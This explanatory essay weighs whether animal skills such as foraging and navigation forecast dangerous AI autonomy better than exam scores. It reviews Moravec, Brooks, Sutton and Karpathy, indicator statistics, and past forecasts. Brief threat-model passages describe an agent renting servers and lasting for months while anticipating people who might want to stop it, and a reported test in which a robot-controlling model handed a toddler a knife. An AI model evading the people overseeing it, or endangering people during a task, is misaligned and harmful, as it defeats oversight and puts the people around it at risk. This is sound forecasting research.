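# Animal-level embodied autonomy as a forecasting benchmark for agentic AI

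## What the proposal claims and how it could be tested

Animal-level embodied autonomy is a proposed benchmark for forecasting when AI systems will be able to do serious harm on their own. Public measures of AI progress mostly resemble human exams, in that a model answers questions in physics, law or mathematics and gets a mark. The proposal is to track abilities of insects and small mammals that exams leave out, such as finding the way home, gathering food across a wide area and staying in working order. It claims that these abilities predict dangerous autonomy in an AI system better than exam scores do.

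Two results from 2026 show why the idea is appealing. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it. Yet in July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Claude plays robotics* that none of the models they tried could steer a robot dog once round an office corridor by sight. Newer models have narrowed the gap. In November, every model that the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) walked a simulated humanoid to its goal in every navigation episode after practice, but none got a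 single item of laundry to stay in the washing machine.

People draw opposite lessons from the theorem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove it does not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Anyone who accepts the animal proposal assumes something like this second view, and also assumes that the corridor is a better warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

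### Three readings

The one-sentence version hides three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

On the necessity reading, every system must reach animal-level skill before it can become dangerously autonomous. An agent that runs for months without help would have to keep track of where it is, notice when an action has failed and keep its supplies up, as a foraging rat does. On the correlation reading, which is much weaker, systems that are better at animal tasks also tend to be better at running on their own, for whatever reason. On the warning reading, animal-task scores give the earliest usable sign of dangerous autonomy among the measures that people can actually take.

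A necessity claim can be true but useless for forecasting. Every AI system needs electricity, for example, but nobody predicts anything from that. A good warning sign need not play any causal role in what it warns of, just as canaries in coal mines warned of gas without producing it. Correlation is easy to find because newer and better-funded models tend to improve on many tests at once, so foraging and autonomy could improve together for years without either helping the other. Forecasters care mostly about the warning claim, but arguments from biology bear mostly on the necessity claim, which is a good reason to keep the two separate.

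### Terms

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, each based on the result of the last one. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent in this sense, but the model behind it becomes one when software lets it run a command, read the result and choose the next command. Embodied autonomy is the ability to perceive, move and act through a real or simulated body, over time, without step-by-step human help.

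"Animal-level" means matching a named species on a named task under stated conditions. The definition is deliberately narrow because a high average can hide poor results on individual tasks. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested language models on text versions of nine laboratory tests for rats and mice. The best model averaged 86.7 percent success against a rodent reference of 78.9 percent, which could fairly be called rodent-level. But in the shuttle box, where an animal learns to change compartments when a signal warns of a shock, every leading model fell short of the rats' rate of about 70 percent, and most managed only 10 to 40 percent. Bugaud also had to estimate the rodent figures from learning curves published by other laboratories, recorded under different conditions, and warns against treating them as precise.

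Dangerous autonomy is the ability to pursue goals for long periods without human help in ways that could do serious harm. The proposal does not predict whether a system will be disposed to use that ability harmfully. Harm also happens without dangerous autonomy. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In text, the models behaved well nearly every time. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Much of this safety problem comes from too little embodied skill, so progress on animal tasks might reduce such accidents while also increasing how autonomous systems could become.

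An exam score is a result on a question-and-answer test of knowledge or reasoning, such as MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Some reasons to distrust such scores as forecasts don't depend on a comparison with animals. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that a model's benchmark performance rarely predicts what it can do in the real world. A University of Sydney (2026) article points to developers who tune their models to the test, which raises scores without any wider gain in ability. Developers would presumably do the same with a foraging test once they had a reason to train on it.

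Much of the evidence concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), researchers trained two such agents for a million steps each on a simulated foraging task with at most 22 points of reward, then scored them over 100 episodes. Both beat an agent that moved at random, but a heuristic agent, which followed fixed rules and learned nothing, did about as well as they did. A high score on an easy foraging task can therefore be very weak evidence of an agent's abilities.

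A language model is a network trained on text, and often on images. Developers can give it tools or a body, which it controls through an interface. At the lowest level of control, the model sets the torque of each motor. At the highest, it issues commands such as "walk forward", which a separately trained controller turns into leg movements. In between, it can write its own controller as a program or train one by reinforcement learning. Berman and colleagues found that scores depended as much on the interface and the robot body as on the model. Models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation tasks when they supervised a trained controller. This makes comparison with animals awkward, because an ant has its own legs and reflexes, while a model given a ready-made gait has been supplied with part of the skill being tested.

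### What makes a good leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome it is used to predict. Economists have used these indicators for decades and have had to define what counts as success. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) treat an indicator that crosses a threshold as a warning of a crisis within the next 24 months. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes indicators of turning points in the business cycle and aims for a lead of six to nine months. It judges a candidate data series by how long and how consistent its lead is. For AI, the lead needed depends on how people would use the warning, since a developer can delay a release in a day but a new law can take years.

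Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, sorts the results into four boxes. A signal that a crisis follows is a good signal (A). A signal with no crisis after it is a false alarm (B), a crisis with no signal before it is a miss (C), and silence when nothing happens is correct silence (D). The four counts give a noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal = (B / (B + D)) ÷ (A / (A + C))

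The ratio is the share of quiet cases in which the indicator raised a false alarm, divided by the share of crisis cases it caught. A perfect indicator has a ratio of zero, and one with a ratio of one or more is of little use.

The ratio can mislead on its own. Across Edison's 28 countries, the real exchange rate had the best ratio of any indicator, but it gave no signal before many crises and ranked fifteenth in the share it predicted. Which ranking matters more depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed case of dangerous autonomy could be far worse than a false alarm, though repeated false alarms also do harm because people stop acting on them. Edison could also set thresholds using 91 past crises, whereas forecasters of dangerous autonomy have no such record and for now must use a substitute outcome, such as the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided.

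One more requirement comes from psychological testing. A new measure has incremental validity if it improves a prediction beyond what existing measures already give. To check this, a statistician fits two models to the same outcome, one with exam scores alone and one with exam scores and animal-task scores together, and compares them:

gain = R²(exam + animal task) − R²(exam)

Here R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. If the gain is close to zero, forecasters learn almost nothing from the animal task that they did not already know from the exam. This can happen even when animal-task scores predict the outcome well on their own.

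### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and eight AI systems, A to H. A "system" here is a developer's whole line of models, because a single trained model mostly stays the same while its successors become more autonomous. Testers give each system an exam and a foraging task, and express the foraging score as a percentage of what a rat collects. After 24 months, they record whether the system can carry out a month-long project without human help, which is their stand-in for dangerous autonomy. An exam score of 80 or more counts as a signal, as does a foraging score of 60% or more.

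| System | Exam score (%) | Foraging (% of rat) | Autonomous within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 75 | yes |
| B | 90 | 30 | no |
| C | 88 | 70 | yes |
| D | 86 | 25 | no |
| E | 84 | 20 | yes |
| F | 70 | 65 | no |
| G | 62 | 35 | no |
| H | 55 | 15 | no |

The exam gives signals A to E, with two false alarms (B and D) and no misses. The foraging task gives signals A, C and F, with one false alarm (F) and one miss (E). The noise-to-signal ratio is (2/5) ÷ (3/3) = 0.40 for the exam and (1/5) ÷ (2/3) = 0.30 for foraging. Foraging has the better ratio, but the exam has fewer misses, much as with Edison's exchange rates.

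Here, foraging scores also help predict autonomy when added to exam scores. Three of the five systems with high exam scores became autonomous, including both of the good foragers but only one of the three poor ones. Among the systems with low exam scores, foraging scores don't help, because F forages well but never became autonomous.

But eight cases are so few that changing C's outcome to "no" would give the exam the better ratio, 0.50 against 0.67. The testers also measured only once, so the table cannot show which indicator crossed its threshold first. If older records showed that A and C had passed 80 on the exam two years before they passed 60 on foraging, a regulator might prefer the exam despite its false alarms.

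### What would refute each reading

One real case like system E would refute the necessity reading. A software agent without a body would be enough if it broke into computers, paid for its own servers and kept going for months, but could not find food in a simulated maze. Testers would have to fix the list of animal tasks beforehand. Otherwise, a defender could reply that renting servers is a kind of foraging, which would make the necessity claim nearly circular. Testers would also have to try the best control interface available, because the failure in the maze might otherwise reflect only a bad controller.

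Refuting the correlation reading requires showing that, across a wide range of systems, those that perform better on animal tasks are no better at running unaided. The result depends heavily on which systems are included. An agent trained only to forage can score well in its maze and do nothing else. A sample full of such specialists would weaken the correlation, whereas a sample of general-purpose models might show a strong one.

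The warning reading can fail in more ways. Animal-task scores might rise together with autonomy or after it, and so give no warning. They might rise earlier but still not improve on forecasts made from exam scores. Testers can also measure long unaided work directly, and if those measurements already rise steadily, forecasters may not need animal tasks. A negative result would count against the warning reading only if the tasks were good. *ForagerSim* (2026), which presents a simulator with tasks inspired by animal foraging, argues that few benchmarks for embodied AI require a system to build and use a map. A model could do well on the others without this skill, which makes an animal's foraging impressive.

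A brief search found no published study that compares models' animal-task and exam scores with a later measure of dangerous autonomy. Bugaud covers half of this design, with thirteen models and named rodent tasks, but did not test what those models could later do unaided. The cases for and against the proposal therefore have to rely on partial evidence, including old forecasts, robots and simulated survival.

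## The argument from evolution, and the replies to it

The main theoretical reason to watch animal skills comes from natural history. Animals could see, move and feed themselves for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could talk. In the 1980s several roboticists concluded that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that everything else rests on them. Getting from there to a forecast about dangerous autonomy takes five steps:

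1. Evolution spent far longer on sensing, moving and staying alive than on language and abstract thought.
2. An ability that took evolution longer is harder to build into a machine.
3. Language and abstract thought depend on the older abilities and work badly without them.
4. Pursuing goals for a long time without help draws mostly on the older abilities.
5. So a machine cannot become dangerously autonomous before it reaches roughly animal-level skill, and its progress towards that level is the thing to watch.

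Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks gave the classic arguments for steps 1 to 3. Moravec also came close to step 4, since he expected robots to make more of their own decisions as they became more competent. Step 5 combines the necessity reading with the warning reading.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give one the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

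In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes the experience behind the argument. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether. Nearly twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

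Moravec explained this by evolution. Survival depended on seeing and moving for so long that large parts of the brain became efficient at both, whereas rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are not very good at it. People don't notice the older skills because everyone has them. Moravec also estimated the size of the gap, partly by comparing computer vision programs with the nerve circuits of the retina. He judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. November's two results, the Riemann proof and the failure to keep laundry in the washing machine, fit the same pattern.

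It is less clear whether the pattern holds in general. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it. A test would need a broad sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because those are the interesting ones. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

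A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 400 tasks are split evenly into four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all 400, the correlation between human difficulty and machine difficulty is zero. If the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both are left out, the correlation among the other 200 is perfectly negative, even though each task is as difficult as before.

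Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of a problem easy for people and hard for machines. Performance jumped around 2012 with deep learning, whose main ideas predate *Mind Children*. He warns that a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics at any time, so a low score on an animal task is less reassuring than Moravec's paradox suggests.

He would instead separate easy tasks from hard ones by whether their domain is closed or open. Machines reason well in closed domains, where the rules are complete and a program can check the answer, and much less well in open ones such as law. Mathematics with a proof checker is a closed domain, so the Riemann proof is only weak evidence against this view. An agent that has to run for months works in an open domain whether or not it has a body. Exam scores could therefore be poor forecasts for a reason unrelated to animals.

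### Brooks's timeline

Brooks bases an argument on how long the stages of evolution took in both *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). The table gives his date for each stage and the share of the time since the first cells that had passed by then.

| Arrival | Years ago, according to Brooks | Share of time already passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 0% |
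| Photosynthetic plants | about 2.5 billion | 29% |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 84% |
| Insects | 450 million | 87% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 99.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.93% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | over 99.999% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | over 99.999% |

Some of these dates are off (archaeologists put the start of farming nearer 11,000 years ago), but correcting them would not change the overall pattern. Brooks concludes that language, expert knowledge and reason are fairly simple to add to a creature that already has "the essence of being and reacting", by which he means the ability to move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

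The dates support this argument less well than they seem to. Most of the 3.5 billion years passed before there were any animals. If elapsed time measures difficulty, then photosynthesis and the complex cell were among the hardest steps, and no roboticist has to reproduce either. It is fairer to time the evolution of sensing and moving from the first animals. By Brooks's dates, insects appeared 100 million years after the first vertebrates, and another 450 million years passed before writing appeared. Counted that way, insect-level autonomy took much less time to evolve than abstract thought.

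How long an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of its difficulty, because natural selection does not work towards a target. A long gap may mean that the ability was hard to reach, or only that it would not have helped earlier animals. Counting how many times each ability evolved independently gives the opposite ranking from Brooks's, since eyes evolved dozens of times and powered flight four times, but grammatical language apparently evolved only once.

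Step 3 needs a separate argument, because the hardest part of a job is not always the part to do first. Brooks considers a rival reading of his timeline, in which symbols were the key invention. On that reading, evolution sped up once symbols appeared, so AI researchers could skip the slow early part and start with them. He replies that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own because, without careful grounding, the symbols did not match what the sensors delivered and what the motors could do.

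One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks without any central plan. One module lined the robot up with a can. The arm's modules detected that the wheels had stopped turning and started the reach, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. None of these modules sent messages to the others. Herbert was good evidence against giving the robots of 1990 hand-written descriptions of the world, but far from enough to establish a law about abstract thought. Moravec did not expect reasoning programs to wait for bodies. He thought they would become superhuman separately, while roboticists built up from simpler abilities, and that someone would combine the two at the end.

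In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), a direct reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh grants that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can choose each move just by looking at the board, because a piece either fits or doesn't, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires the host to work out how many people are coming, whether there are enough cups, and whether the loaded tray can be carried safely to the parlour. Kirsh argues that perception alone also fails when a task involves predicting what other agents will do, preparing for events out of sight, or adapting advice given from another point of view.

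These are what a dangerously autonomous agent would need most. To last for months among people who might want to stop it, the agent would have to anticipate them and take precautions against events it cannot yet see. An insect's skills cover very little of this, which makes step 4 doubtful. Kirsh concedes that in humans such activities rest on reliable control systems. The necessity reading therefore remains tenable for creatures with bodies, but it is still an open question whether software needs the same foundation.

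### Whole animals as the target

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar research programme because of worries about method. In *Why not the whole iguana?* (1978), he objected that AI researchers modelled fragments of human thought, such as chess, cut off from perceiving and acting. He suggested modelling a complete but simple creature, even an imaginary one such as a three-wheeled Martian iguana, as long as it had an environment to cope with. A complete creature leaves less room for tricks that work only on an isolated problem.

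Stewart Wilson, who coined the word "animat" for an artificial animal, turned this into a procedure in *The Animat Path to AI* (1991). Researchers start with a whole animat in a simple environment and look for the least machinery that lets it meet its needs. They then make the environment or the needs more demanding, and add machinery only when the old design fails. A forecaster could use the graded environments as a scale.

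Zador and colleagues propose a stricter standard, the embodied Turing test, in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, for example. The researchers want to direct work towards abilities that all animals share, on the theory that these are the foundation for the human ones. The test is a poor danger sign, because a machine could be very capable without moving like any known animal, and a perfect artificial beaver would pose little danger to people.

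*Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024) compares the honey bee with the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A honey bee has fewer than 960,000 neurons and, judging from the fruit fly, fewer than half a billion connections between them. Llama 3.1 language models have between 8 billion and 405 billion adjustable weights, at least 16 to 810 times the bee's number of connections. Yet the bee navigates over several kilometres, chooses among flowers that come and go, and helps to maintain a colony. It can fly without practice and needs only about twenty minutes of flight around the hive to learn its surroundings.

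Marshall and Barron attribute the difference to structure. A transformer begins as one kind of block repeated many times and has to learn everything from data. A bee's brain has specialised parts that save computation by exploiting regularities in what they process. One region, for instance, processes the pattern of polarised light around the sun and passes the result to a circuit that tracks the bee's heading. In their view, a transformer produces only a "facsimile" of autonomy, because it extends patterns in its training data and becomes unreliable outside them.

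Their comparison of training times is uneven, since they also describe evolution as 600 million years of pre-training. Marshall also has a commercial interest through Opteran, which bases robot software on insect brains. Their claim that transformers do no reasoning is harder to defend now that one has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The bee's efficiency is still striking, but it partly undercuts the case for bees as a warning sign. If a million neurons are enough, bee-level autonomy needs little computing power, and the obstacle is a design that nobody has found yet. Scores could jump with almost no warning once somebody finds it.

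### Agency by kind of animal

"Animal-level" covers very different animals, and some theorists have tried to order them. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes four kinds of agent on the evolutionary line that led to humans. At each stage, a new layer of control supervises the ones below it. The last column of the table adds a rough counterpart for a language model that acts through software.

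| Kind of agent | Model animal | What the animal can do | Rough counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | lizard | act towards a goal and check the result | run a command, read the error, try again |
| Intentional | squirrel | imagine options before acting, and hold back an impulse | write out a plan and compare alternatives |
| Rational | great ape | monitor its own decisions and grasp causes | find a flaw in its own reasoning and change approach |
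| Socially normative | human | share goals and keep to common standards | divide work with others under agreed rules |

Tomasello's basic idea of agency is feedback control, in which an agent compares its situation with a goal, acts to reduce the difference and then compares again. This definition doesn't require a body, so a language model that can run commands and read their output meets it.

Such a system develops in an odd order by Tomasello's standards, because it learns something like the upper layers from text before a developer adds the bottom one. Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996) raises the same puzzle. He grades creatures by how they arrive at good behaviour: by natural selection, by trial and error, by testing actions in an inner model, or, at the top, by using tools from their culture, above all words. A language model starts with words, which belong to the top grade.

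One possibility is that the upper layers can exist without the lower ones, and that animals acquired them in this order only because of their history. Another is that a language model's upper layers are less reliable than they seem, because there is nothing old and reliable beneath them. If so, we should expect plans that read well but fail over a long series of actions, which testers can check for directly in software as well as in a maze.

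### Starting from text

AI developers have tried both orders for software agents, action first and language first. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described an action-first project called Universe to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). Its agent used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages and was meant to learn by acting. But an agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Karpathy now thinks the project came far too early. Today developers train computer-using agents on top of a language model, which supplies the knowledge and internal representations that the earlier agents lacked.

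A network that learns to predict text can pick up a good deal about planning without physical experience, because people with bodies wrote the text. Repair manuals, recipes and accounts of failed projects record which action follows which, and what to do when something goes wrong. Evolution had no finished intelligence to copy, whereas engineers have a huge written record of one. This is the most serious problem for step 3, although Marshall and Barron's argument about unreliability outside the training data still applies to any plan the record does not cover.

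Brooks would have objected that typed input and output are not physically grounded. He preferred the physical world because he considered it "its own best model", always up to date and complete, as long as a robot senses it appropriately and often enough. But a computer system has much the same advantage for a software agent. The agent does not have to remember what a file contains, because it can open the file again. Its commands and their results are both text, so it does not have to match symbols to noisy camera images. Brooks's answer to the symbols-first reading is therefore much weaker in this environment.

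Software still runs on machines that need electricity, cooling and repair. An agent that rents a server leaves this work to the data centre's staff, who do the same for any other customer. A defender of the necessity reading could say that such an agent depends on human help and so isn't fully autonomous. That would make the reading true by definition, but any harm the agent caused would be just as bad.

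### Squirrels and ghosts

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, made the best-known recent statement of the animal view. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is only a small veneer. His argument is more about learning than about bodies. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts, so it learns from the results whether the action was good. A language model learns to predict what a person would say next. In normal use it does not find out what the right answer was, and unexpected results do not change it. Sutton therefore considers text a poor starting point even when developers add reinforcement learning later.

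Patel objected that people also learn by copying. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called this kind of learning a small addition to the trial-and-error learning and prediction that humans share with other animals.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replied that animals do not start from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it began with random muscle movements, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does. Evolution gave the zebra a brain that was mostly ready. Nobody is going to rerun evolution for machines, so training on internet documents is the practical substitute, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He considers the resulting model more like a ghost than an animal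 because it is an imperfect distillation of what people have written.

Patel later raised a good objection with Karpathy. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass down a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA cannot store the connections directly, but answered that training on text both fills the network with facts and builds general methods for solving problems. He suspects that the facts hurt performance, because agents rely on them and do badly when a task departs from what the internet contains. His view on this is close to Marshall and Barron's.

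If Sutton is right, the benchmark should measure learning from experience during ordinary activity. Mammals have this ability, and testers could measure it in a system without a body. A robot with a fixed walking program would score well on movement but would not learn from experience at all. If Karpathy is right, animals may be a poor guide. He thinks developers might make ghosts more animal-like over time, but also that ghosts might stay permanently different and still be "properly world-altering". The second outcome would contradict the necessity reading.

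In a later post, *The space of minds*, Karpathy adds that animal minds developed under pressure to survive in a dangerous physical world, and acquired drives for power and status along the way. A model could match a squirrel's skills without having those drives, or pick up similar drives from human writing without having the skills. Even a very good score on an animal-level benchmark would therefore be little evidence of a model's disposition.

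Experts still disagree widely about how much of intelligence language models lack. Sutton has since told Sequoia Capital, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom MIT's Poggio Lab interviewed, holds that intelligence is prediction, whatever material it runs on, and that language models already have real intelligence.

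### Which reading survives

The necessity reading fails in its general form because steps 2 and 3 both depend on the path that one lineage happened to take, and a software agent can avoid most of the problems that made bodies essential to animals. A narrower version holds for an agent that has to do its own physical work without people or ready-made machines. Any long-running agent plausibly also needs some counterpart of a forager's basic abilities, but it needs them in the environment where it operates, and a test there would be more informative than a maze.

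The correlation reading is the strongest. Foraging and long software projects share some demands, such as recovering from mistakes and learning along the way, so a general-purpose system that improves at one may well improve at the other. Moravec's paradox, if even roughly true, is another reason to include animal tasks, because it implies that scores on them will not simply follow exam scores. A measure that did would have no incremental validity.

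Evolution gives the warning reading little support, and step 2 counts against it. If sensing and moving are the hardest abilities to build, machines will acquire them late. An agent that needs a body would then become dangerous at about the same time as its animal scores reached the threshold, so the scores would give no advance warning. An agent that works in software could become dangerous while its scores were still low. Partial progress might still give some warning, for instance if systems reached insect level years before rodent level. But that depends on machines' scores climbing steadily through those levels, and forecasters cannot learn from the history of animals whether they will.

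## Past forecasts that measured machines against animals

Researchers have compared machines with animals since at least the 1980s. In the most detailed attempt, Moravec estimated how much computing power a robot would need to match a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person, then used the falling price of computers to predict when robots would reach each level. Several of his dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

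### Moravec's arithmetic

Moravec started with the retina because its circuits are fairly well understood and he had spent years writing programs that do similar work. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he estimates that the retina checks about a million small patches of the image for an edge or a movement, roughly ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each check:

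1,000,000 patches × 10 checks per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second. The circuitry that does this weighs about 0.02 grams, which works out at 50,000 MIPS per gram of nerve tissue. The rest is multiplication:

- rat brain: 1 gram × 50,000 = 50,000 MIPS
- human brain: 1,500 grams × 50,000 = 75 million MIPS, which he rounds to 100 million

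The rat figure comes from *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), where Moravec calls the method "a risky extrapolation". He assumed that a gram of any nerve tissue does as much computing as a gram of retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that scaling by the number of neurons instead had given a human figure ten times lower. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the signals passing between neurons and got an upper limit a thousand times higher.

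These disagreements have a limited effect on the forecast dates. According to Moravec, computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only 10 to 15 years. Even a poor estimate therefore gives a fairly definite date for the hardware, which is probably why the method appealed to forecasters.

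The table shows the levels in the 2008 article. Moravec gave dates only for lizard-like robots (2010) and human-level ones (2040). Except in the insect row, the last column is calculated from his figure of 10,000 MIPS for a home computer in 2008, assuming a doubling every one to two years.

| Level | MIPS | What the robot should be able to do | Home computers reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 | follow a prepared route using a few landmarks | 1993 |
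| Lizard | 20,000 | do simple chores, each programmed in advance | 2009–2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | learn on the job from rewards and penalties | 2011–2015 |
| Monkey | 5 million | rehearse a task in a mental simulation first | 2017–2026 |
| Human | 100 million | abstract and generalise | 2021–2035 |

Some of these levels don't follow from the retina estimate. A mouse has a smaller brain than a rat, but the mouse-like robot gets twice the rat's computing power. The lizard level was 5,000 MIPS in the 2000 paper and 20,000 in 2008, but the forecast date was 2010 both times. Moravec seems to have chosen the number to suit the computers he expected in 2010 and then picked an animal to match it.

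### What existed when the dates came

The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec (1998) forecast. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he expected cheap machines to match the human brain's computing power in the 2020s. In 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card for about $2,000 that performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is his figure for the brain. Those operations are not quite the instructions he had in mind, but even a tenfold correction would shift the date by only a few years. Bostrom noted in a 2005 postscript that the fastest supercomputer had already passed the same mark, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed.

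Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be machines as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, but no such general-purpose machine exists yet. He was right about a smaller product. Robot vacuum cleaners that map the home, return to their chargers and empty their own dust are now common. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that no laboratory has shown a home robot that can get through a cluttered house with even one step in it. Brooks excludes small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children. He also had not seen a robot carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door. Brooks has long predicted slow progress and runs a company that makes a rival kind of robot, so he may be biased, but a working demonstration would be easy to point to if one existed.

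Moravec had said it would count against him if robots still lacked some skills once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. By his own figures, robots have had enough computing power to match a lizard for more than fifteen years. A defender could answer that his figures were too low, or that the software needs more time. The second answer is plausible, but a defender who gives it abandons the claim that made the forecast useful, which was that the path up through the animals "demands no great theories or insights", so steady engineering would turn each new level of hardware into the matching level of skill.

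The first big mistake was to equate matching a brain's computing power with matching the animal's behaviour. A chart in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, ranks animals by the smallest computer "needed to mimic their behavior", but nobody had mimicked the behaviour of a whole mouse on any computer. The chart shows estimates of how much computing each brain does, and matching that amount is little evidence that anyone knows what to compute.

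The broader idea that AI improves as computers do has held up much better. Language models became widely useful in the decade when Moravec expected human-level hardware to become cheap. But they came before the lizard-, mouse- and monkey-level robots he predicted, so those robots could not have served as an early warning.

### The argument over "insect-level intelligence"

Insects are the lowest animal level in these comparisons, and writers have disagreed about which decade machines reached it. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the computers of the 1970s had the computing power of insects and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". In *Mind Children*, Moravec described the best machines of 1988 as having minds more like those of insects than of people. He then wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that personal computers had matched insect nervous systems in 1999. In 2008 he still compared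 robots with insects, although by then he rated a personal computer as equal to a guppy's brain.

In 2021, commenters on a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed whether anyone had meant such comparisons seriously. The post, *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021), urges people to replace the vague term "outside view" with more specific ones, such as comparison with a class of similar past cases. One commenter gave insect-level intelligence as an example of such a class. A few years earlier, this commenter had often heard that AI had just reached insect level, at about the same time as computers reached insect-level power. People took this as a sign that human-level AI would follow human-level hardware, perhaps soon. The commenter thought the argument had deserved more suspicion, because Bostrom, Moravec and Brooks had all made similar comparisons decades before.

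A second commenter replied that Bostrom's sentence was probably a quip, and that "insect-level" meant little more than "pretty dumb". Bostrom had offered no evidence about insects, and the systems of the 1970s could not plausibly have matched an insect. Moravec might have meant only particular behaviours, such as following a scent trail or flying towards a light. The same commenter thought Bostrom's main point had aged well, which was that early AI failed because its computers were too small.

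The first commenter conceded that Bostrom might have been joking and that Moravec's discussion in *Mind Children* was brief and not very rigorous, but maintained that Brooks had been serious. Brooks wanted to build robots with insect-like abilities and work up from there, and he mostly judged them by how well they walked and avoided obstacles. The second commenter then admitted that they believed simulated robots moved roughly as well as insects because of "very fuzzy evaluations", based on videos and a few book chapters.

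Moravec's 2008 article supports the narrow reading of what he meant. He points out that ants get lost when something interrupts their scent trail, much as factory robots get confused when something blocks a corridor. The comparison is fair, but it covers only tasks that robots could already attempt. Ants also search new ground for food and find their way home with it, which a robot on a fixed route cannot do.

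Whether these claims were serious or casual hardly matters to a forecaster. Serious claims would disagree by decades about when machines reached the lowest level, and casual ones would not be based on any measurement. "Insect level" had no test attached, so people could announce it based on their own impression that a machine resembled an insect.

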